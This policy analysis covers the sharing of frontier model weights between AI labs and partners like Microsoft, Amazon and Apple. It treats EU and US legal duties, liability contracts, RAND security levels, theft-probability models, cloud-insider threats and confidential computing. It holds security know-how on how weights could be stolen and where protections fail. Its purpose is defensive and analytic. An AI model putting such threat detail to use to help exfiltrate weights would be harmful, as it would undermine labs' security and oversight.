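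A fixed threshold weakens as training methods improve, because developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations. Europe's one-third test holds up better because it is relative to the compute used to train the original model. If a lab needs only 2 × 10²⁵ operations for a model that used to take 6 × 10²⁵, the threshold for modifiers falls from 2 × 10²⁵ to about 6.7 × 10²⁴. Modifiers probably become more efficient at the same time, so the threshold still marks a change of roughly the same importance. But the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk is fixed, and efficient models will eventually fall below it unless the Commission lowers it or designates those models individually.

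Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Regulators who can't measure a training run themselves have to rely on the developer's figure. Campaigners and researchers raised this problem in a November open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, and asked for the means to verify the computing power and test results that labs report.

### The rules applied to four cases

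The table shows who would probably carry the main duties for the model.

| Case | EU AI Act | California, and New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft serves an unchanged OpenAI model | OpenAI | OpenAI, if the model is over 10²⁶ |
| Microsoft fine-tunes an OpenAI model | OpenAI, or also Microsoft above one third | OpenAI for the original; unclear for the altered model |
| Apple distils Gemini into its own model | Apple | Nobody, unless Apple's model is over 10²⁶ |
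| A customer tunes licensed MAI weights | Microsoft | Nobody, unless the MAI model is over 10²⁶ |

Microsoft still has duties for the product when it serves an unchanged model. Since August, for example, companies offering a new chatbot in the EU have had to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. Microsoft could also launch a model before OpenAI does, as it did with GPT-4 in Bing. Under the current rules, Microsoft's European launch would place the model on the market and make OpenAI its provider that day, even if OpenAI was not ready. OpenAI would therefore want its contract to give it a say in the launch date.

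Light fine-tuning by Microsoft changes little under these laws, but the larger "mid-training" that Nadella has described could matter more. While Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's confidential methods, it can presumably find out how much computation went into training a model. After those rights expire, it may have to estimate the figure or accept the lower European threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations.

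Apple is the provider of the models it has distilled because it develops them and releases them under its own name. Its smallest model has 3 billion parameters, so by the usual rule of thumb it counts as a general-purpose model after training on about 5.6 trillion tokens. Apple doesn't have to count the computing power Google used to train Gemini, but for the systemic-risk threshold it does have to count the operations Gemini uses to write private training examples, including those Apple discards. These operations are unlikely to make much difference, because if Gemini used 100 billion weights per token, it would have to write about 50 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

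Apple's largest model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, is harder to classify because Apple hasn't made clear whether its weights started as Gemini's. If they did, Gemini's training compute would count towards the total, and Apple would be a modifier subject to the one-third test. If Google built the model specially for Apple, Apple might still be the provider, because it had the model developed and released it under its own name. These duties begin only when a model reaches the EU, and Apple said in June that the new Siri would not initially be available on iPhones there.

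The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final law instead uses California's definition of a covered model, so it no longer includes the distillation rule.

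A customer that tunes Microsoft's licensed MAI weights is very unlikely to become a provider. For a model like MAI-Thinking-1, the customer would have to train on about 11 trillion tokens, a third of what Microsoft used. The Commission might also decide that Microsoft, not the customer, changed the model, because it considers who controls the weights and Microsoft keeps them in its own data centres. The tuned version would then be another stage of Microsoft's model, and Microsoft would be responsible for it too.

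### When the partner doesn't have the training records

A partner below the one-third threshold doesn't have to give the AI Office documentation as a model provider. The AI Office would have to ask the lab, which can describe the original model but may know nothing about the partner's changes. National authorities can examine the partner's product, but the strict rules on high-risk systems don't apply to most products.

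Missing records may not be a serious obstacle for a modifier above the threshold, because it has to document only its own work and can test the finished model for dangerous abilities without knowing how the lab trained it. Its estimate of computing power is allowed to be off by up to 30%. The Commission can also run its own tests on the model.

The hardest case is a model that the lab has barred from the EU. A partner that sells it there becomes the provider of the whole model and has to publish a summary of the training data, which it may never have seen. Without the lab's help, the partner probably can't comply and would have to keep its product out of the EU.

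Labs must give companies that build on their models enough documentation to integrate them properly. A company that doesn't get it can complain to the AI Office, which has opened a channel for such complaints, according to Mätzler. The right covers what a product maker needs to know, such as a model's abilities and limits, but it wouldn't entitle Microsoft to the training recipe for o1.

Under the agreement New York Governor Hochul described when signing the original RAISE Act, a developer reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated third party has modified may state the limits of its knowledge (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). California's law defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, is controlled by it or shares an owner with it. If New York uses the same test, Microsoft is probably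 unaffiliated with OpenAI, and OpenAI could report that it didn't know how Microsoft had changed the model.

Under the European rules, the Commission can order OpenAI, as the provider, to take a model off the market, but copies would still be running in Microsoft's data centres. OpenAI could withdraw those copies only if its contract with Microsoft allowed it to, and the companies haven't published such a term.

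### How contracts divide liability

The Commission's guidelines cover duties under the AI Act but don't settle who must compensate someone harmed by a model. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person can claim against the maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can also be liable as its manufacturer. The test for substantial modification has no fixed computing threshold, so a partner that removed a safeguard with little computing power could owe damages for the resulting harm without being the model's provider under the AI Act.

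A contract between a lab and its partner can't take away an injured person's claim, but it can determine which company ultimately pays. The usual tool is an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses from a certain kind of claim. A lab would typically cover claims about the model as delivered, such as a claim that the lab copied copyrighted books to train it. The partner would cover claims about its own changes and products. Both would normally want a cap on what they could owe. Microsoft, OpenAI, Apple and Google don't appear to have published how their agreements divide these costs.

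Suppose a court orders Microsoft to pay $100 million because a fine-tuned OpenAI model gave a user dangerous advice, and OpenAI has promised to cover faults in the original model up to $40 million. OpenAI pays $40 million and Microsoft $60 million if the fault was in the original, but Microsoft pays everything if its fine-tuning caused the fault. To find the cause, the companies could ask both versions the same questions. If the original refuses and the fine-tuned version answers, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. Both companies would therefore want to keep an untouched copy of the original. The test is less useful if the original sometimes gave the same advice and fine-tuning only made it more common.

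Fines are harder to pass on. The Commission would fine the provider regardless of the contract, and the law governing the contract would determine whether the provider could recover the money from its partner. Some courts refuse to enforce promises to reimburse fines, because a company that can pass its fines on to someone else has less reason to obey the rules.

A partner's customers can sometimes see the terms that apply to them. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial Copilot customers against copyright claims over the tool's output and to pay any resulting damages, provided they used the built-in filters. A customer that tunes licensed weights would need to check whether it gets similar protection and whether that protection still applies after it changes the model.

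## Whether more holders of frontier weights mean more risk

A company that holds a lab's weights can lose them to a thief, and a company with a licence can release a product that the lab considers unsafe. Some partners pose only one of these risks. Amazon runs Claude on its own machines, so a thief could steal the weights there, but Amazon has no known right to release Claude in a form that Anthropic has rejected. Microsoft poses both risks because it has OpenAI's weights and a broad licence to use them.

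### RAND's five security levels

RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the best-known study of weight theft. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies. The study focuses on weights because they combine everything that makes a model expensive, including data, computing power and better training methods. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but RAND estimates that a thief with a model's weights could run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

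The researchers found 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. They estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one and defined five security levels (SL):

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
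| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

The last two levels are far apart. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn the top level into requirements for data centres, describes attackers with expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art".

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a lab that reaches SL4 gains little protection if it sends them to a partner at SL2.

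### How secure the weights are now

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. RAND had earlier counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time, citing press coverage of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders. Meta had sent LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. These leaks are probably the best evidence that extra holders add risk, although neither developer guarded its copies as closely as labs now guard their strongest models.

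Most large developers have at least promised to protect their weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that 11 companies' policies covered weight security. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some developers have made no public commitments, and that securing hardware supply chains and buildings would probably take years.

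Anthropic has published more than most developers about its security. Its February 2026 risk report says that its "ASL-3" protections should stop most attackers who don't work for a state. These protections require a second employee to approve access and limit how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which helps because the weights fill several terabytes. Anthropic does not claim to stop states that use new kinds of attack, and its August report says no other frontier developer can either, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary.

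Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies. It also expects AI to help attackers sooner than defenders. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers who already use AI to work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. Stealing weights also becomes more attractive as labs close off easier routes by getting better at blocking unauthorised distillation and checking their customers.

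Even so, Anthropic now promises less than it once did. Its old policy would have required SL4 for more capable models, but since February 2026 it has treated SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic argues that it would fall behind if it alone paid for such measures. It has kept its existing protections and started two "moonshot" research projects, listed in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach the top level.

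### A simple model of theft

Suppose each company that holds a lab's weights has a 2% chance of losing them in any year, and that a theft from one company makes a theft from another no more or less likely. The chance of at least one theft in five years is then:

One holder: 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

Three holders: 1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26.1%

The second exponent is 15 because three companies each have to get through five years.

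The 2% is only an illustration, and the lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of the real figure. If five companies had each held frontier weights for three years, the chance of no theft would be 74% at a yearly risk of 2% per company, and still 21% at a yearly risk of 10%. A theft by a skilled thief may also go undetected.

The table changes the other assumptions. In each row, the lab alone would have a yearly risk of 2%.

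| Assumption about the two partners | Chance of theft in five years with all three holders |
|---|---|
| 2% each, independent | 26% |
| 2% each, but half of every holder's risk comes from flaws they all share | 18% |
| 2% each, and all the risk comes from shared flaws | 10% |
| 0.5% each, independent | 14% |
| 0.5% and 6%, independent | 35% |
| 2% each, and each partner adds one percentage point to the lab's own risk | 33% |

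Cloud companies often share flaws because they buy many of the same chips and software. A flaw in a widely used Nvidia chip could expose the weights at all three companies, but it could also expose them at the lab even if the lab had no partners. Extra holders therefore add less risk when their weaknesses overlap.

Unequal security can matter more than the number of holders. Two well-defended partners raise the risk from 10% to 14%, but replacing one of them with a poorly defended partner raises it to 35%. A lab should therefore care more about its weakest partner's security than about the average.

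The last row shows that when partners connect their systems, a thief who breaks into the partner may be able to reach the lab through a supplier's login or a shared engineering tool. Shared suppliers can therefore make an extra holder less dangerous than the simple calculation suggests if the lab already used the supplier, or more dangerous if the lab took it on for the partnership.

The model also treats each company as a single target. But a cloud company that sells access to an AI model runs it in many places. *CloakLM* contrasts this with training, which usually runs on purpose-built clusters that are more uniform and easier to control. So a partner that serves an AI model to customers around the world probably adds more risk than one that keeps a single encrypted backup.

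### Habryka's argument about cloud companies

The companies that run the machines could also steal the weights. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in a November 2025 post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, that a lab's weights are at most as secure as its computing providers. The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it intends to handle catastrophic risks.

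Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was then in force. Its ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Corporate espionage teams were on the list of attackers it had to stop. Habryka's argument has four steps:

1. The policy makes no exception for espionage teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Claude is available in so many regions that its weights must be in many of these companies' ordinary data centres.
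3. With a senior executive's approval, such a team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights, so Anthropic probably doesn't meet its own standard.

The second step holds for Amazon but was doubtful for Microsoft, because Claude apparently still ran on Anthropic's infrastructure when customers bought it through Microsoft.

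Much of the dispute concerned the word "insider". The policy excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who had "persistent access" to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic (2026) records in the policy's version history that, until May 14, 2025, the exclusion covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Eight days after widening it, Anthropic announced that it had activated the standard. In *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, it promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

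Habryka understood "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that if the word also covers people at cloud companies, the exclusion applies to 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of the 50 to 100 that readers would expect.

Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, answered that Habryka's scenario was out of scope. He also doubted that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable.

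Later in the discussion, Karnofsky said he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights. On that reading, the policy does cover a data-centre employee who can reach the machines but isn't authorised to access the weights. His impression was that Anthropic is highly protected against such people, but he said he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners.

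The remaining technical question is whether people who control the building and the hardware can get the weights without permission. One commenter thought they could not, at least at Amazon. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee can read customers' data, and NCC Group, a security firm, found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have often defeated its protections. He also pointed to a paper in which Anthropic recommended safeguards that most data centres lack.

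The commenter makes the stronger argument about a single dishonest employee, but Habryka makes the stronger one about a whole company acting on an executive's orders, because Amazon controls the software that enforces the restrictions.

Habryka guessed that there was a 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider it worthwhile to try to steal Claude within a year. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, objected on Twitter that doing so would almost certainly be a felony and would permanently damage Microsoft. Habryka compared it to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, another large fraud with a poor ratio of reward to risk. Even 6% seems high, because all three companies earn money from Claude and would lose the trust of their best-known AI partners. But Habryka is right that Anthropic's promise covered corporate espionage teams whether or not they had a strong motive to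 steal.

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording. But Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still lists corporate espionage among the threats the company defends against, and still defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights. It doesn't explain whether a cloud company's staff can be insiders.

### How far confidential computing helps

Ordinary encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent over a network, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing also protects them while the model runs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes its main parts as encrypted memory, proof of which software a machine is running, and tight limits on what can go in and out.

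A lab could use confidential computing with a cloud partner by sending the partner an encrypted copy of the weights and keeping the key. When one of the partner's servers starts, it sends the lab a signed attestation of its software, and the lab sends the key only if it has approved that software. The server then decrypts the weights inside protected memory, and the approved software outputs answers but never the weights.

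A technician who copied the server's memory would get only scrambled data. The lab could also end the partnership by refusing to send the key to any machine that started after the contract expired. That would solve much of the problem Anthropic would face if it stopped selling Claude through Amazon, which currently has a usable copy.

This depends on who approves the software. If the cloud company does, as Amazon appears to in its newest Bedrock system, the technique mainly protects the lab from the company's employees. Everyone also has to trust the chip maker, because a flaw in the chip's design could expose the weights at every holder at once. An attacker with enough time alone with the hardware may find such a flaw.

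Confidential computing suits hosting much better than a broad licence, because a lab can't keep the weights secret from a partner that has paid for the right to inspect them. Microsoft may also fine-tune OpenAI's models, and *AI Security Priorities* points out that training done after the main run needs the same protection as inference, so OpenAI would have to approve every training program Microsoft wanted to run on the weights. Apple reportedly trains its models on Gemini's internal computations, which confidential computing would normally hide.

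A simpler measure is to keep the weights in fewer places. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests storing them only in the data centre where the model was trained and perhaps a few others, mainly so that outsiders could monitor how people use the model. But a lab with customers on three clouds would have to turn many away or serve them more slowly.

### More companies that can release a model

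Perfect security would not stop a partner from using its licence carelessly. The argument that licences make releases more dangerous has three premises:

- A partner with a licence and enough computers is a new independent actor.
- The more independent actors there are, the more likely it is that one of them releases something rashly.
- A lab can't take back its know-how, so the danger outlasts the licence.

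Microsoft fits the first premise well for models it already has. It can run them, change them and build them into products without help from OpenAI's staff. It launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023 although OpenAI had reportedly advised it to slow down. But Microsoft relies on OpenAI for the next model, owns part of the company and shares its revenue, so it has reasons to avoid an open conflict. It also presumably has no right to publish OpenAI's weights, the only kind of release that nobody could reverse.

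Tests found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model was much better at cyberattacks than its predecessors, so Anthropic offered it only to invited organisations, according to rud.is. Anthropic then released Fable 5 to the public, with the same weights but more filters to block dangerous requests. A partner with those weights and a licence like Microsoft's could have sold the model without the extra filters, unless its contract required them.

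The second premise comes from a 2016 paper by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, which describes a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several well-meaning people can take an action that affects everyone. Each person estimates, with some error, whether the action would do more good than harm. The most optimistic person decides whether it happens, and that person is likely to have overestimated the benefits.

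Suppose releasing a model would be harmful, with a value of −1 on some scale, and each company's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A company releases the model if its estimate is above zero.

| Companies that can release the model | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 58% |

The companies could correct for this by being more cautious when others can also act. With three companies, each would have to act only if its estimate were above about 0.6, instead of zero, to bring the total risk back to 16%. They could also agree to require majority approval. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board could have served this purpose, but Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 on users in India before the board had reviewed the test.

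That test and the Bing launch support the premise but also show its limits. OpenAI itself released GPT-4 about five weeks after Microsoft launched its chatbot, so the public would soon have had the model anyway. Companies that share test results are also likely to make the same mistakes, which weakens the curse. The greatest danger would come from a model that OpenAI had decided never to release. Microsoft has had rights to OpenAI's internal models since October 2025, but the companies haven't disclosed whether it may build products on them.

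The curse can also work in the other direction. If every company has a veto, the most pessimistic one can block a release that would do a lot of good, such as a model that finds security flaws before criminals do.

The third premise is the easiest to defend. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the 2024 study's approach to the methods behind AI models. It identifies 44 kinds of attack and proposes five "insight security levels", which match the classes of attacker in the earlier study. Weights are a large file that a lab can lock up and monitor, while methods are spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories. RAND notes that an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation or by leaving a screen in view.

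When Microsoft's research rights end, by 2030 at the latest, its engineers will still know what they learned from OpenAI.

Still, know-how loses value quickly. OpenAI's method for training o1 was a secret in 2024, but by 2026 researchers had published the basic techniques for making reasoning models. Engineers also take methods with them when they change jobs, with or without a licence. Microsoft has access to OpenAI's methods but has not yet built a general model as strong as OpenAI's best. Know-how makes it easier to build a dangerous model, but a company still needs money, chips and a good team.

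Some know-how also makes a partner safer. Engineers who understand how OpenAI trained a model to refuse dangerous requests are less likely to undo that training by accident when they fine-tune the model. If a partner will hold the weights anyway, a lab that keeps its safety methods secret may increase the risk.

### Why several holders might be safer

The simple theft model treats the lab's own copy as being as safe as its partners' copies. It may be less safe, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft have defended data centres against serious attackers for much longer than AI labs have. Labs also have weaknesses unrelated to cloud partners. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights. According to rud.is, in April 2026 contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that gave access to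 Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, for about two weeks. They did not get the weights. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the gap the same day.

If a lab moved its only copy of the weights from its own machines, with a 2% annual risk of theft, to a cloud with a 0.5% risk, the risk over five years would fall from about 10% to 2.5%. The actual improvement would be smaller, because the lab's staff would still need access and a thief could go through them. But few labs can do without a cloud partner. A lab without one would need to build its own data centres, which takes years and billions of dollars, and its new security team might do worse than Amazon's.

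Amazon runs versions of Claude in clouds built for secret and top-secret US government work. Security is stronger there, and users need a clearance and must work on approved networks. But as of February 2026, Anthropic did not monitor how they used the models in those clouds.

Cloud companies aren't equally secure, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that attackers got into Microsoft's email systems. Habryka wrote that people in the field generally consider Microsoft's data centres less secure than Amazon's or Google's, but he was not confident about this. In the theft model, one less secure partner could cancel out the benefit of two secure ones.

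Another argument for having more than one holder is that it limits a single company's power. If only one company had the most capable model, the people who ran it could decide who used it and for what. They could keep the best version for themselves, and outsiders would have to rely on their claims about what it could do. A second company with the weights can test the model itself. It can also keep serving customers if the first company collapses, as Microsoft was prepared to do when OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023.

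Habryka makes a more extreme version of this argument. He is unsure whether good security at Anthropic would be good for the world. A lab that expects competitors to steal its model has less reason to spend $100 billion on training it, which could slow the race between labs. Governments could also use stolen weights to check whether a model developed in secret threatened them. Habryka calls this a terrible substitute for proper audits but doubts that anything better will come soon.

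Theft is a very harmful way to get these benefits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves would not face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage companies to release models safely. A licensed partner does face them, but a licence does little to spread power if the partner is Microsoft or Apple, which already had far more money and customers than any AI lab. An independent auditor could check a model under supervision without getting the right to sell it. Worries about power are therefore a better argument for outside audits than for giving another large company the weights.

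The last objection is that secrecy protects less than it seems to, because anyone can download open-weight models that are only some months behind the leading closed ones. According to rud.is, one of the best of these, GLM 5.3, is as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, someone who stole Mythos 5's weights would gain little beyond what they could already download.

With a typical lag, the thief would gain a few months. Suppose a model stays ahead of every open one for nine months. At 2% a year per holder, the chance that someone steals it during that time is 1.5% with one holder and 4.4% with three. But a lab replaces its best model regularly, so the chance of losing some model while it is still ahead remains close to the original 10% or 26% over five years.

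Those months can be valuable to defenders. While Anthropic restricted Mythos 5, it worked with other organisations to secure critical software before attackers had a similar tool. A theft in the first week would have taken away most of that time and mattered much more than one in the ninth month. Labs and their partners therefore have the most reason to limit copies before and just after a model's release, and can relax somewhat once open models catch up. A licence that gives a partner every new model immediately, including those the lab keeps for internal use, creates extra copies when a theft would do the most harm.
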